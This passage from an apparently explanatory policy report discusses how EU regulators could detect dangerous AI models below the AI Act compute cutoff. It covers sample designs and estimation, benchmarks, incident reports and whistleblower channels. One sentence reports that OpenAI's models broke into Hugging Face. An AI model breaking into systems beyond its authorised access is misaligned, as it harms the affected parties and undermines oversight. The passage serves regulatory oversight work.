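The second design finds the largest number of dangerous models, but it gives no information about the other 835 models. The third finds about half a model fewer on average, but it gives a little information about them. To estimate the total, each dangerous model found in the suspicious group counts as 1.25 models (100/80), and each one found in the rest counts as about 42 (835/20). With only 20 evaluations in the larger group, the estimate would be very rough, but a single confirmed find there would be a strong reason to distrust both the cutoff and the list of suspicious signs.

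Regulators would first need a list of models to sample from. They could sensibly start with only open-weight models, which are easy to find and test. Closed models below the cutoff are harder because their developers may never have dealt with the regulator, and the law would have to require them to give testers access. To limit costs, testers could run a cheap benchmark for one or two dangerous skills on the whole sample and save full evaluations for the models that do well.

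Incident reports cost regulators less than sampling, but in Europe developers of models that the compute screen misses usually don't have to file them. Official channels can be slow even for leading companies. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

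Outsiders and employees can help catch some of the models that the compute screen misses. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) describes three new ways to report suspected violations to the Commission: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee could reveal that a developer had understated its training compute or hidden its use of a teacher model. But these tools are for reporting broken rules, and a developer whose dangerous model really is below the cutoff may not have broken any. A tip about such a model would be more useful as a reason to put it in the suspicious group or to ask the scientific panel for an alert.
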